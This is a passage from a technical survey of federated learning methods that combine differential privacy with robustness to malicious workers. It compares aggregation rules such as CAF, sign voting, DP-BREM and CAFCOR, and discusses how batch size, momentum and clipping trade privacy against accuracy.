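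Allouah and colleagues compared CAF with standard rules on images of handwritten digits, where five of 15 workers were malicious, and on pictures of clothing, where three of 13 were. The network had 431,080 parameters. When the attackers flipped labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy on both tasks, nearly the same as training without attackers, while the best of the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median reached just above 50%. When the attackers reversed their gradients, CAF came close to 80%, again the best result. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores, matched CAF on clothing with flipped labels but did much worse in the other cases.

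These tests used the noise level of central DP with ε = 13.7 per record, the mildest privacy setting in the paper. The workers' data also differed, which hurts the median and related rules even without noise. The results support CAF as a general-purpose rule, but they do not show how much of its lead comes from handling noise. For a server that receives noisy updates and has no data of its own, CAF still has the best combination of proven guarantees, speed and test results among the rules in this section.

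### Sending only signs

Another way to limit malicious workers is to restrict what each worker can send. Zhu and Ling (2022), in *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*, let each worker train its own copy of the model. A penalty keeps the copies close to the server's model without forcing them to be equal, which helps when the workers' data differ. In each round, a worker sends a plus or minus sign for each parameter to show whether its own value or the server's is larger. The server moves each parameter by a fixed small step for every sign it receives. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the step was 0.0001, so three malicious workers could move a parameter by at most 0.0003 per round. Sending only signs also reduces a worker's upload for a network with 368,000 parameters from about 1.5 megabytes to 46 kilobytes.

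For privacy, each worker either flips each sign with some probability or adds Gaussian noise to the difference before taking its sign. If a worker keeps the true sign with probability p, Zhu and Ling give the privacy budget as ε = ln(p/(1 − p)). Sign flipping works like the randomised yes-or-no survey, with one question per parameter. At ε = 0.4, workers send the true sign about 60% of the time.

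Their analysis bounds the remaining training error by the sum of two terms. One grows with the square of the number of malicious workers, and the other with the amount of sign flipping. They describe the defences as decoupled because no term multiplies these two quantities. The sum can still be large. At ε = 0.2 with 3 malicious workers out of 30, the sign-flipping term is about 17 times the malicious-worker term, ignoring constants.

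The noise helps attackers by weakening honest votes. At ε = 0.2, an honest worker sends the true sign 55% of the time, so its vote counts as a tenth of a full vote on average. If all 27 honest workers agree on a parameter, their votes add up to about 2.7, which is less than the 3 votes from three malicious workers who vote the other way without randomly flipping their signs. At ε = 1.38, the 27 honest votes add up to about 16 and easily outweigh the malicious ones.

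The private version performed about as well as the same method without privacy. Zhu and Ling tested it with 3 malicious workers out of 30 on digits and 2 out of 20 on colour photographs. When the workers' data differed, the geometric median and a simpler sign-based method almost failed, while Zhu and Ling's method still learned. But the attacks were mild. Malicious workers either sent random values, whose signs mostly cancel, or copied an honest worker.

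The privacy guarantee is the main weakness of this design. The ε covers a single round, but training on the photographs took 80 passes through the data. The formula for flipped signs also covers only one parameter. A record can change many signs, and each one adds its own ε, so a record that changed 100 signs at ε = 0.4 each would have a bound of 40. A designer using the sign-based rule can avoid this second problem by first adding as much Gaussian noise as the standard formula requires, because taking signs afterwards reveals nothing more.

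### Using the noise as a test

*Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses privacy noise to recognise honest updates, whereas the methods so far treat it as an obstacle. Honest workers must draw their noise from a distribution known to the server, so the server can discard any update that does not look like a sample from that distribution.

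The test requires noise to dominate each update, so workers use small batches of 16 records. Each worker scales every record's gradient to length exactly 1, adds up the 16 gradients and adds the noise. The sum of the gradients has length at most 16, while the noise has length about 250 in a model with 100,000 parameters, based on a standard deviation of 0.79 per coordinate at ε = 2 for the whole run. The server then filters the updates in two stages.

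The first stage checks the noise in two ways. The squared length of an update must lie within three standard deviations of its expected value, a window of about ±1.3% for 100,000 parameters. The server also compares the distribution of the update's coordinates with the expected bell curve, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It discards an update if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This test discards roughly one honest update in 20, but it prevents an attacker from putting its whole update into a few coordinates.

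The second stage catches attackers who add the required noise to a harmful gradient. The server holds a few labelled examples, computes a gradient from them and scores each update by its inner product with that gradient, which is high when the two point the same way. It adds up each worker's scores over the rounds and uses only the updates from the workers with the highest totals. This works for the same reason as CAF. The noise has a length of 250, but its standard deviation along the server's gradient is only 0.79, so the signal from honest workers can still be detected even though it is much smaller than the noise.

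The method can handle a malicious majority because it uses outside information. Without that information, no rule can work once half the workers are malicious, because the server cannot tell which half is honest. In the experiments, two examples per class were enough, which is 20 images for the ten digits.

The next table gives accuracy when 60% of the workers trained on flipped labels.

| Task | ε = 2 | ε = 0.125 |
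|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96% | 82% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 80% | 68% |
| Postal digits (USPS) | 86% | 60% |
| Tissue images (Colorectal) | 74% | 45% |

At ε = 2, these results nearly match private training without attackers. Most of the drop at ε = 0.125 comes from the privacy noise. Xiang and colleagues report similar accuracy with 90% malicious workers when ε is at least 0.5, and noticeable losses on some tasks at 0.25 and 0.125. They kept the number of honest workers fixed, at 20 for MNIST and clothing and 10 for the other two tasks, and added malicious ones, so a 90% malicious share on MNIST means 180 attackers and 20 honest workers. In a federation of fixed size, a larger malicious share would leave less honest data and fewer honest updates to average out the noise.

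They also report large gains over earlier methods. On clothing under the ALIE attack, their method reached 79% accuracy with 60% malicious workers at ε = 2, compared with 61% for the 2021 follow-up by Guerraoui and colleagues with 40% malicious workers at ε = 3.46. On digits, their method reached 86% with 60% malicious workers at ε = 0.125, and they quote 43% for the sign-based method with 10% malicious workers at ε = 0.4. Part of the gain comes from having clean data at the server, which the earlier methods lacked.

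The method's most obvious drawback is its need for clean data. Twenty images of digits are easy to get, but a server that coordinates hospitals would need patient records that cover every diagnosis and that it may use without privacy protection. The server also needs an estimate of how many workers are honest. If half are honest and the server assumes 80%, accuracy on the postal digits at ε = 0.125 falls from 64% to 54%. Underestimating is much safer, since accuracy stayed at 64% when the server assumed 20%.

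The checks on the noise are also weaker than Xiang and colleagues argue, because both ignore the order of the coordinates. An attacker can draw 100,000 values from the correct bell curve and rearrange them to point in a harmful direction. Sorting is enough to find the right order, so the attacker doesn't need the search through d! possibilities that led Xiang and colleagues to dismiss this attack. The attacker puts its largest value where the harmful direction has its largest entry, its second-largest where the direction has its second-largest, and so on. If the entries of the harmful direction roughly follow a bell curve, the result points almost exactly along it. It passes both checks as often as pure noise does, and its harmful part has a length of about 250, compared with at most 16 for honest gradients.

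Only the second stage would then protect the model. It rejects updates that point against the server's gradient, but an update that points in the gradient's direction and is 15 times too long would receive a top score and could make the model overshoot badly. Xiang and colleagues did not test such an attack, and they left backdoors to future work. Their results hold for random noise, flipped labels and reversed copies of the honest updates, including attackers who behave honestly at first, but the 90% figure may not hold against other attacks.

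### Networks without a server

Some federations have no server. Each worker keeps its own model, sends a noisy copy to its neighbours in a network and combines what it receives. The aggregation rule then has a second job, because the honest workers' models must also converge towards each other. Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, found that the rule itself multiplies the effect of the noise. When clipping does not shorten any gradients, the error that remains after long training is of the order

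(ρ² + χ²) · (M² + C²),

where M is the maximum length of a gradient and C sets the noise level. The number ρ measures how far the rule's result can lie from a weighted average of the honest neighbours' models, relative to the distance of the farthest honest neighbour. The number χ² measures how unequal the honest workers' influence on one another is. If both are zero, as for suitable averaging without attackers, neither the noise nor the gradients leave a lasting error. A rule with a large ρ² + χ² turns the same noise into a large one.

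Ye and colleagues compared the trimmed mean with two other rules. In self-centred clipping, a worker shortens the difference between each neighbour's model and its own when that difference is too long. In the iterative outlier scissor (IOS), a worker averages the models it has, discards the one farthest from the average, and repeats this once for each neighbour it suspects is malicious.

They tested the rules on handwritten digits with 12 workers, two of them malicious. Each honest worker held images of only one digit.

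| Rule | ρ² + χ² | Result under the two strongest attacks at ε = 4.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.06 | Unstable without noise, failed with it |
| Self-centred clipping | 2.77 | Unstable without noise, failed with it |
| IOS | 0.11 | Worked well with and without noise |

Without malicious workers, the noise hardly affected accuracy under any of the rules. With malicious workers, accuracy fell as Ye and colleagues raised the noise, which lowered ε from 4.72 to 1.77. IOS lost the least accuracy. The ranking was the same in a network of 100 workers with 30 malicious ones, although ε was 53 there, too high to offer meaningful protection.

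The formula predicts this ranking but not the size of the errors. The 0.11 for IOS matches the paper's bound when a worker discards every malicious model. If the worker keeps some, the corresponding bound on ρ rises from 1/3 to 15. The theorem behind the formula also requires ρ to be below about 0.04 with ten honest workers, which even IOS does not meet.

All three rules still evaluate updates using distances or single coordinates, and the noise term in the full theorem grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The test model was a simple classifier with a few thousand parameters, so IOS's advantage may not hold for large networks.

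## Setting clipping, batch size, momentum and number of rounds

Every aggregation rule works better when the privacy noise is small relative to the gradients. With the privacy budget and the rule fixed, four settings can still change that ratio: the clipping threshold C, the batch size b, the number of rounds T, and momentum, which is the weight a worker gives to its own past updates.

### From a privacy budget to a noise level

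The Gaussian formula used so far covers one round. For a whole training run, Allouah and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate to

s = k · (2C/b) · max{1, b·√(T ln(1/δ)) / (mε)},

where m is the number of records a worker holds and k is a constant that accounting software works out for the particular system. The formula assumes that workers draw a fresh random batch in every round and that the batch is small compared with m. Random batches help because a record that is not in the batch leaves no trace in that round.

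If a hospital with 10,000 records trains for T = 1,000 rounds with C = 1, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and, for simplicity, k = 1, then √(T ln(1/δ)) is about 107.

- With a batch of 50, the second entry in the braces is 50 × 107/10,000 = 0.54. The maximum is therefore 1, and s = 2/50 = 0.04.
- With a batch of 100, the second entry is 1.07, and s = 0.021.
- With a batch of 500, the second entry is 5.4, and s = 0.004 × 5.4, which is 0.021 again.

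Doubling the batch size halves the noise until the batch reaches mε/√(T ln(1/δ)), here about 93 records. Above that, the batch size cancels out, so a larger batch leaves the noise unchanged.

The maximum keeps the noise from falling below about 2C/b, because the privacy loss rises steeply below that level. The lowest noise in the SMEA experiment was at this level, and doubling it cut ε by about 70% without lowering accuracy. A designer whose noise is near 2C/b can often get much more privacy by adding noise, with little loss of accuracy.

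| Setting | Noise | What the filter receives | What to change when accuracy is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Falls as the batch grows, up to the crossover | Honest updates that lie closer together | Raise it to the crossover |
| Rounds | Grows with √T in each update | Noisier updates, unless momentum rises too | Cut rounds if the loss has stopped falling |
| Momentum | No change to the noise added, but less of it in what workers send | A narrower honest spread, with some lag | Raise it if the run is long enough |
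| Clipping threshold | Proportional to C | No improvement once C is below most gradient lengths | Lower it to typical gradient lengths, or raise it if accuracy is poor even without noise |

### Batch size

Guerraoui and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on the phishing data with 11 workers, five of which were malicious and used the ALIE or FOE attack. They trained the 69-parameter logistic regression for 1,000 rounds on 8,400 records, clipped gradients to a maximum length of 0.01 and combined the updates with MDA.

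| Batch per worker | DP alone | MDA under attack, no noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training suffers badly | Not good enough | Not good enough |
| 50 | Lowest loss within about 50 rounds | Lowest loss within 100 rounds | Noticeably worse |
| 500 | Works | Works | As good as with neither noise nor attack |

Each defence alone worked with 50 records per batch, while both together needed 500. Training with neither needed only 10.

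Part of the gain at batch size 500 came from weaker privacy. The experiment held ε constant for each round, so the noise fell tenfold as the batch grew tenfold. But workers used each record ten times as often, so the formula for a whole run gives a total ε about ten times as large. With a fixed total privacy budget, the noise would not have fallen tenfold.

The same group's follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, covers a larger model and counts the extra privacy workers get from sampling batches at random. Its 15 workers trained a 79,510-parameter network on images of clothing for 300 rounds. In 2,295 runs, Guerraoui and colleagues tried nine batch sizes from 25 to 1,500, three privacy levels, two attacks, three or six malicious workers and four robust aggregation rules.

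Without attackers, private training reached close to 80% accuracy at most batch sizes, compared with 84–85% without noise. Under the more serious attacks, training needed batches of at least 1,000 records to match the accuracy that DP alone reached with about 50. Noise explains much of this difference. At ε = 0.2 per round and with 60,000 images, the noise vector has a length of about 12 for a batch of 50 and 1.7 for a batch of 1,000, while clipping limits gradients to a length of 2. Batch size matters less without attackers because averaging over workers and rounds removes much of the noise, whereas a robust rule has to distinguish honest updates from malicious ones in every round.

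Larger batches were not always enough to keep accuracy high. With six malicious workers using ALIE and ε = 0.05 per round, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with 1,500 records per batch. When the six used the weaker FOE attack instead, accuracy depended heavily on the aggregation rule, and MDA did best.

This gain did not require a weaker privacy guarantee. With 60,000 images, 300 rounds and ε = 1 for the whole run, the crossover is at a batch size of about 1,000 records, so increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 reduces the noise at the same ε.

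Studies of private training without attackers also show that the gains then level off. In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) split the error of a noisy gradient into a part from random sampling and a part from privacy noise. They proved that, as the number of rounds grows without limit, the effective privacy noise stops depending on the batch size, though larger batches still reduce the sampling part. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020), training curves for image networks were nearly identical across batch sizes when the total privacy budget stayed at ε = 3 and the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size.

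For the hospital with a batch of 100, the sampling error of the average gradient has length at most about 0.1. With 69 parameters, the noise vector has length 0.18, so raising the batch size above the crossover still makes the updates more alike. With a million parameters, the noise has length 21, and reducing the sampling error makes no visible difference.

### Rounds and momentum

Under a fixed privacy budget, cutting the number of rounds to a quarter halves the noise in each round. This helps little if the server simply averages the updates, because the noise then cancels over fewer rounds. A robust rule, however, has to work from a single round's updates, which are noisier in a longer run.

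Momentum lets the cancelling happen before the server filters. In the method of Allouah and colleagues, a worker sends

(new message) = β · (previous message) + (1 − β) · (new noisy gradient).

With momentum β, each worker sends a running average of its noisy gradients over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. Averaging causes no further privacy loss because the gradients already contain their noise. Once the average has settled, its noise is √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times that of one gradient, which is 23% at β = 0.9 and 7% at β = 0.99, the value used in the SMEA experiment.

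In the earlier example with a hundred workers, noise with a standard deviation of 10 let ten attackers shift the median by 1.4. Suppose each worker keeps the same underlying number over many rounds and sends a running average with β = 0.99. The standard deviation of the noise in each report falls to 0.71. The workers' underlying numbers still differ with a standard deviation of 1, so the total standard deviation is 1.23 and the attackers can shift the median by 0.17.

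Momentum cannot remove the differences between honest workers that come from their data. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, the part of the variance between honest workers that comes from noise shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, while the part that comes from differences in their data does not shrink. Raising β therefore stops helping the filter once those differences contribute more to the variance than the remaining noise.

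The disadvantage of momentum is lag, because the average includes gradients from older versions of the model and points the wrong way if the model has moved far since. Allouah and colleagues limit this lag by tying momentum to the learning rate γ, with β = 1 − 24Lγ, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. In one round, the gradient can change by at most γL times the length of the server's update. These changes add up over about 1/(24Lγ) rounds, so the lag is at most about 1/24 of the length of a typical update.

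A running average that starts at zero also takes many rounds to approach the gradient's value. At β = 0.99 it reaches 63% of a constant gradient after 100 rounds and only 26% after 30, so such a high value suits runs of many hundreds of rounds. Momentum should therefore be higher when there are more rounds. The noise in the hospital's messages is 0.0015 per coordinate whether it trains for 1,000 rounds with β = 0.99 or for 250 rounds with β = 0.96. The shorter run is better only if 250 rounds are enough for the model to learn.

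Momentum does not remove the need for large batches. The follow-up by Guerraoui and colleagues used β = 0.99 at the workers and still needed batches of 1,000. Momentum is also useful when the noise is not added locally. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* uses it with a trusted server to reduce the sampling error in the robust rule's inputs. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies two running averages in a row for the same purpose, without privacy noise.

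### Clipping

The noise is proportional to the clipping threshold C. While most gradients are shorter than C, lowering it reduces the noise and leaves those gradients intact. Once most gradients are longer than C, lowering it further does not help, because it shrinks the gradients and the noise by the same proportion.

Clipping also introduces a bias when the workers' data differ. Suppose ten honest workers train a model with a single parameter, and each worker's gradient is the parameter minus the worker's preferred value. Nine workers prefer −1 and one prefers 9, so the best common value is 0. At 0, nine gradients are 1 and one is −9, so they cancel. Clipping at C = 1 changes the −9 to −1, which raises the average gradient from 0 to 0.8, and training moves the parameter to −0.89. The unusual worker, perhaps the only children's hospital, loses most of its influence on the model.

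*Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) attributes the bias from clipping to workers clipping without knowing the overall gradient, which can change the direction of the combined gradient. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) reports that this bias generally prevents the standard private method from converging, even without noise. Many analyses avoid the problem by assuming that gradients are never longer than C. The bias adds to any effect of the robust rule, and a filter that discards unusual updates adds bias in the same direction.

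### Clipping differences with Byz-Clip21-SGD2M

Workers can avoid much of the bias by clipping the change in their gradient estimates. A 2025 method, described in *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025), does this for honest workers whose data may differ by any amount. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* adds robust aggregation to it and calls the result Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. In each round:

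1. The worker updates a running average of its gradients, without noise.
2. It subtracts its record, which approximates the estimate the server already holds for it, and clips the difference to length τ.
3. It adds noise to the clipped difference and sends it.
4. The worker adds a small share β̂ of the clipped difference, without noise, to its record. The server adds the same share of the noisy message to its own copy.
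5. The server applies a robust rule to its copies, one per worker, and updates the model.

As training settles, the estimates change less, the differences become shorter than τ, and clipping stops distorting them. In the ten-worker example, the unusual worker's record can reach −9, which takes about 900 rounds with τ = 1 and β̂ = 0.01. A larger β̂ would take fewer rounds, but the server's copy accumulates the noise from every message, and a small β̂ keeps that noise from swamping the gradient.

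Besides dropping the limit on gradient length, the proof restricts heterogeneity only at the starting model. It requires a smooth loss and sampling errors that are rarely extreme. It covers any robust rule whose error is bounded by the total variance of the honest updates. With high probability, the average squared gradient over the run is then of order Δ₀(R + R^(2/3)), where Δ₀ depends on the starting model and, up to constants,

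R = √d/(ε√(n − f)) + √(f/n)·√d/ε + √(f/n).

The three terms come from privacy, from its interaction with robustness, and from robustness itself. In the theorem, with 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, the interaction term is three times the privacy term. The paper's summary table also divides the interaction term by √(n − f), which gives the ratio of about a third mentioned earlier. The theorem's version fits the definition of robustness used in the proof, so it is safer for planning.

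The bound is vacuous for a large model. With a million parameters and ε = 1, R is about 420, but the squared gradient of the untrained model is already at most 2Δ₀. The method clips each worker's whole message, so R doesn't depend on the number of records per worker, and adding records doesn't reduce the noise.

The experiments compared Byz-Clip21-SGD2M with plain clipping plus noise and with the 2023 momentum method, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and two small networks. The aggregation rule averaged each update with its nearest neighbours before taking a coordinate-wise median. When malicious workers sent −10 times the honest average, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M matched or beat both other methods at every setting, with ε from 3 to 23. When they flipped labels, all three methods lost accuracy as the number of attackers grew, but Byz-Clip21-SGD2M usually remained the most accurate, often by a wide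 margin.

These privacy budgets understate the privacy loss. The noise was (τ/ε)·√(T ln(1/δ)), but changing a record can move the clipped difference by up to 2τ. With exact accounting for Gaussian noise, the run labelled ε = 3 has an ε of about 9. However, this guarantee covers all of a worker's data, while the paper promises only record-level protection.

The comparison also disadvantaged the 2023 method, which normally clips each record's gradient and benefits from random batches. When all three methods did both, the results were closer. With 10 of 25 workers malicious and the simpler network, the new method clearly won at ε = 0.3, 1 and 3, but both older ones were slightly better at ε = 0.1. With these changes, the new method has no convergence proof, and the paper found no significant difference between the methods on colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Clipped differences are therefore worth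 trying when the workers' data differ and the budget is moderate, but the evidence doesn't support them as a default.

### The privacy cost of tuning

The digit experiments tested 30 combinations of learning rate and clipping threshold for each method (five rates and six thresholds). The equal number of trials makes the comparison fair in that respect, but the reported ε covers only one run. A hospital network that tuned this way on patient records would use its privacy budget 30 times. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that even the chosen setting can leak information. *DC-SGD* (2025) finds that most existing work ignores the privacy loss from tuning.

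Choosing these settings can use less of the privacy budget if only the winning model is made public. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) cites a result by Liu and Talwar that repeating a search a random number of times uses 3ε in total when each run uses ε and δ is zero. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) uses a newer procedure whose privacy budget grows only logarithmically with the number of repetitions.

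Neither saving in privacy budget applies when the server is untrusted, because the server sees the updates from every run, including the runs that aren't selected. Thirty runs then use about √30, or 5.5, times the privacy budget of one run, so keeping the total fixed requires about 5.5 times as much noise in each run. Malicious workers can also lie about how well each candidate model performs on their data.

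It is better to tune on public or synthetic data with similar gradient lengths and the same number of workers, simulating the attack and noise on that data. Having fewer settings to tune also helps. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* recommends automatic clipping, which removes the threshold from the search. *DC-SGD* adjusts the threshold during training using estimated gradient lengths, and its advantage over methods that need larger searches grows when the comparison accounts for tuning.

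### Workers with little data

Under the hospital's settings, the crossover batch size for a medical practice with 100 records is about one record. Every practical batch size therefore gives the practice the same noise, about 2.1 per coordinate, which is a hundred times the hospital's. Momentum with β = 0.99 reduces the noise in the practice's messages to 0.15 per coordinate, but in a model with a million parameters the noise vector still has a length of 150.

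*Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) describes the same limit for private training in general. The dataset must be large relative to the number of batches it is divided into, or the noise overwhelms the averaged gradient. But when workers' data differ, large batches slow convergence, so training needs more passes over the data, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

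Fewer rounds would reduce the noise in each update, but the running average would then cover fewer updates, as with the hospital. At a fixed ε, a practice can reduce the noise substantially only by pooling records with other practices, training a much smaller model, or no longer relying only on each update's own noise to hide it.

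## Alternatives to noise added by each worker

A medical practice with 100 records has to add so much noise to its update that the server learns very little from it. If the server instead filters the exact updates and adds noise only to the result, the filter can use everything in the practice's update, and noise added once can protect every worker. When nobody trusts the server, cryptographic protocols can filter the updates and add the noise instead. The amount of noise needed depends on the filter, and for a median it can be larger than the local noise it replaces.

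### How much noise a filter's output needs

In the earlier example with a hundred workers, ten attackers shifted the median by 0.14 without added noise and by 1.4 when each worker added noise with a standard deviation of 10. A trusted server that takes the median before adding noise therefore avoids nine tenths of the shift. It must still add enough noise to the median to hide each worker's number, and that noise must be scaled to the median's sensitivity, the most it can change when one worker's data changes.

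Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, compare sensitivities on the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, any one of which may change by at most 1. The average can change by 0.2. The median changes by 1 if the 5 becomes a 4. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest numbers averages the other three, so it can change by 0.33. In general, the sensitivity is 1/n for the average, 1/(n − 2f) for a trimmed mean that drops f numbers at each end, and 1 for the median. Adding workers lowers the first two but not the median's.

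A median therefore needs as much noise as one worker's number would need by itself, which is 10 in the example. (The server must first clip all numbers to a known range, since no finite noise can hide a number that may be arbitrarily large.)

| 100 workers, 10 malicious | Malicious push | Privacy noise in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers add noise, server takes the median | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Server takes the exact median, then adds noise | 0.14 | 10 |
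| Server takes the exact trimmed mean (ten dropped at each end), then adds noise | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Adding noise after an exact median gives the worst result of the three, and the trimmed mean gives by far the best. The trimmed mean's advantage shrinks as the server drops more values. With 40 malicious workers, the server has to drop 40 values at each end, and the average of the remaining 20 needs noise of 0.5, five times as much as a plain average needs. Gu and colleagues also found that, in training, adding noise after taking the median of exact updates gave low accuracy even when nobody attacked.

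Changing one worker's number rarely moves the median far, because many workers' numbers usually lie close together around the middle. But the privacy guarantee has to hold for every dataset, including one with a wide gap in the middle, where a single change can move the median a long way. DP-BREM avoids this problem by averaging clipped updates, and *Giskard* avoids it by adding noise to counts of workers instead of to the median.

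### Clipping around a running centre

DP-BREM assumes a trusted server and protects single records. It builds on a 2021 method without privacy, "learning from history", by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi. In each round:

1. Each worker draws a random batch of about b records, clips every record's gradient to length C and averages the results.
2. The worker adds this gradient to its running average (with momentum β = 0.9 in the experiments) and sends the exact running average to the server.
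3. The server subtracts its own previous result, the centre, from each worker's message and clips the difference to length τ.
4. The server adds up the clipped differences, adds Gaussian noise once, divides by n and moves the centre by the result.
5. The server uses the new centre as the combined update.

As a formula,

new centre = old centre + (1/n) · [Σ clip(messageᵢ − old centre) + noise].

Clipping messages around the previous result allows a much smaller threshold τ than clipping around zero, because honest messages usually lie near that result. If 10 of 100 workers are malicious, they can shift the result by at most 0.1τ per round. The honest workers pull it back, and with f malicious workers out of n the error settles at τ·f/(n − f), here 0.11τ, as long as τ is large enough that honest messages are not clipped.

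This filter has the same sensitivity as a plain sum. One record can change its worker's gradient by at most C/b. The weights in a running average add up to 1, so the record can change the worker's message by at most C/b too. Clipping never moves two vectors further apart, so the sum of clipped differences can change by at most C/b, or 2τ if that is smaller.

Gu and colleagues derive error bounds for the method without privacy, with noise from each worker, and with noise after clipping. In the table, v is the typical error of an honest gradient and σ sets the noise level. The numbers are for v = 1 and √d·σ = 10, and leave out a factor that all three bounds share.

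| Method | Bound | No attackers | Ten attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | v·√(1 + f) | 1 | 3.3 |
| Each worker adds noise | (v + √d·σ)·√(1 + f) | 11 | 36 |
| DP-BREM | v·√(1 + f + √d·σ) | 3.3 | 4.6 |

When each worker adds noise, attackers multiply its effect. In DP-BREM the two effects add up under the square root.

*DP-BREM*'s proof assumes that the honest workers' running averages are independent draws from one distribution, which rules out heterogeneity between those workers. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* calls this assumption unrealistic and says that the resulting rate contradicts a known lower bound. The full bound does look too good, because some error always remains with a fixed privacy budget and a finite dataset. For a fixed ε, σ has to grow with the square root of the number of rounds T, yet the bound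 still falls towards zero as T^(−1/4).

The proof also assumes that the old centre lies close to the honest average, and noise can make this false in a large model. With the digit experiment's settings (C = 10, σ = 0.06 and 100 workers), the noise in the centre is 0.006 per coordinate, which gives a vector of length 6 for a million parameters, while τ starts at 1. The honest workers can then pull the centre back by at most 1 per round, while each round adds new noise of length 6. The error builds up to about 18, three times the error from one round's noise alone.

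The stated privacy budgets are too low as well. The usual formula for Gaussian noise with random batches contains e^(1/s²) − 1, where s is the ratio of noise to sensitivity, but the paper uses e^(1/(2s²)) − 1. By the usual formula, the run labelled ε = 3 has an ε of about 4.6. The accounting also assumes that a record affects only the rounds in which its worker draws it, but the running average carries its gradient into later rounds.

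The experiments don't depend on the convergence proof, and their data did differ between workers. In the digit task, most of the 100 workers held only three or four of the ten classes. As the share of malicious workers grew, DP-BREM usually lost less accuracy than five alternatives, including a noisy median and plain clipping with central noise. However, plain clipping with central noise did better than DP-BREM at ε = 2 on a task with handwritten letters and digits from 400 writers. DP-BREM's protection added 8% to 16% to each worker's computing time.

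Choosing τ is harder because the best value depends on the attack. The next table gives accuracy on the handwriting task at a stated ε of 4. In the "Manipulating the Byzantine" (MTB) attack, the attacker looks for the most harmful update that still lies within the spread of the honest updates.

| Attack | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| FOE, 20% malicious | 6% | 44% | 39% |
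| MTB, 20% malicious | 55% | 48% | 43% |

The threshold that works best against MTB fails almost completely against FOE. A designer who doesn't know the attack should choose a middle value and accept some loss against both.

### Replacing the trusted server with cryptography

DP-BREM+ gives the same result when the server may try to read the updates. A filter built from clipping and addition suits secure aggregation much better than a median does, since the workers can clip their own differences and the system only has to check the lengths. It works in three phases:

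1. Each worker clips its difference and splits it into secret shares, which reveal nothing until enough of them come together. It sends these to the other workers with a proof that the length is at most τ. The workers and the server check the proof without seeing the difference, and they discard the input if the check fails.
2. The workers generate the noise together. Each contributes random bits, and the combination of everyone's bits forms random numbers that nobody knows. A standard formula, the Box–Muller transformation, turns pairs of these numbers into Gaussian noise while they are still in shares.
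3. The workers add their shares of the valid differences and of the noise. The server reconstructs only the noisy sum.

When workers generate noise jointly instead of each drawing a share alone, malicious workers cannot leave out their part or send a harmful vector in place of noise. The system needs a majority of honest workers.

The overhead per worker grows in proportion to n·f·d. For 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, and a million parameters, this is about a billion numbers per round, ignoring constant factors, or a thousand times the size of one update. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy only with the trusted-server version, because the secure version computes the same sum. They give no running time for the secure version, so a designer would have to build a prototype before relying on it.

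### Noise that cancels between pairs of workers

Before training with CAFCOR, the 2025 method by Allouah and colleagues, every pair of workers agrees on a secret random seed, which takes one round of encrypted messages. In each round, worker i clips its averaged gradient gᵢ to length C and computes

noisy gradientᵢ = clip(gᵢ) + uᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, with vᵢⱼ = −vⱼᵢ.

Worker i draws the noise uᵢ alone, with variance σ_ind² in each coordinate. It generates the noise vᵢⱼ, with variance σ_cor², from the seed it shares with worker j. Worker j generates the same numbers and subtracts them, so they cancel when the server adds the two updates. Each worker then sends a running average of its noisy gradients, and the server combines these with the CAF filter.

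Secure aggregation uses the same technique, but with secret numbers so large that a single message is meaningless. CAFCOR's shared noise is only as large as privacy requires, so the server can still filter individual updates.

The next table applies the paper's privacy theorem to 100 workers, 10 of them malicious. The unit s is the noise each worker would need under local DP.

| Method | Noise in one update | Noise left in the honest average |
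|---|---|---|
| Local DP | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| CAFCOR, ten workers reveal their seeds to the server | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| CAFCOR, nobody reveals seeds | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Central DP with a plain average | none | 0.01 |

The average improves, but each update is at least as noisy as under local DP, so filtering is no easier. Also, the noise that two partners share cancels fully only if the filter gives both the same weight. If CAF lowers the weight of one honest worker, part of the noise that worker shares with the others stays in the result.

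For strongly convex losses, the privacy error is of order (f + 1)d/(n²ε²). With 10 malicious workers out of 100, this is a ninth of the error under local DP. This advantage disappears as the malicious share approaches half. It also depends on CAF, because replacing CAF with a trimmed mean increases the error to f times that of local DP.

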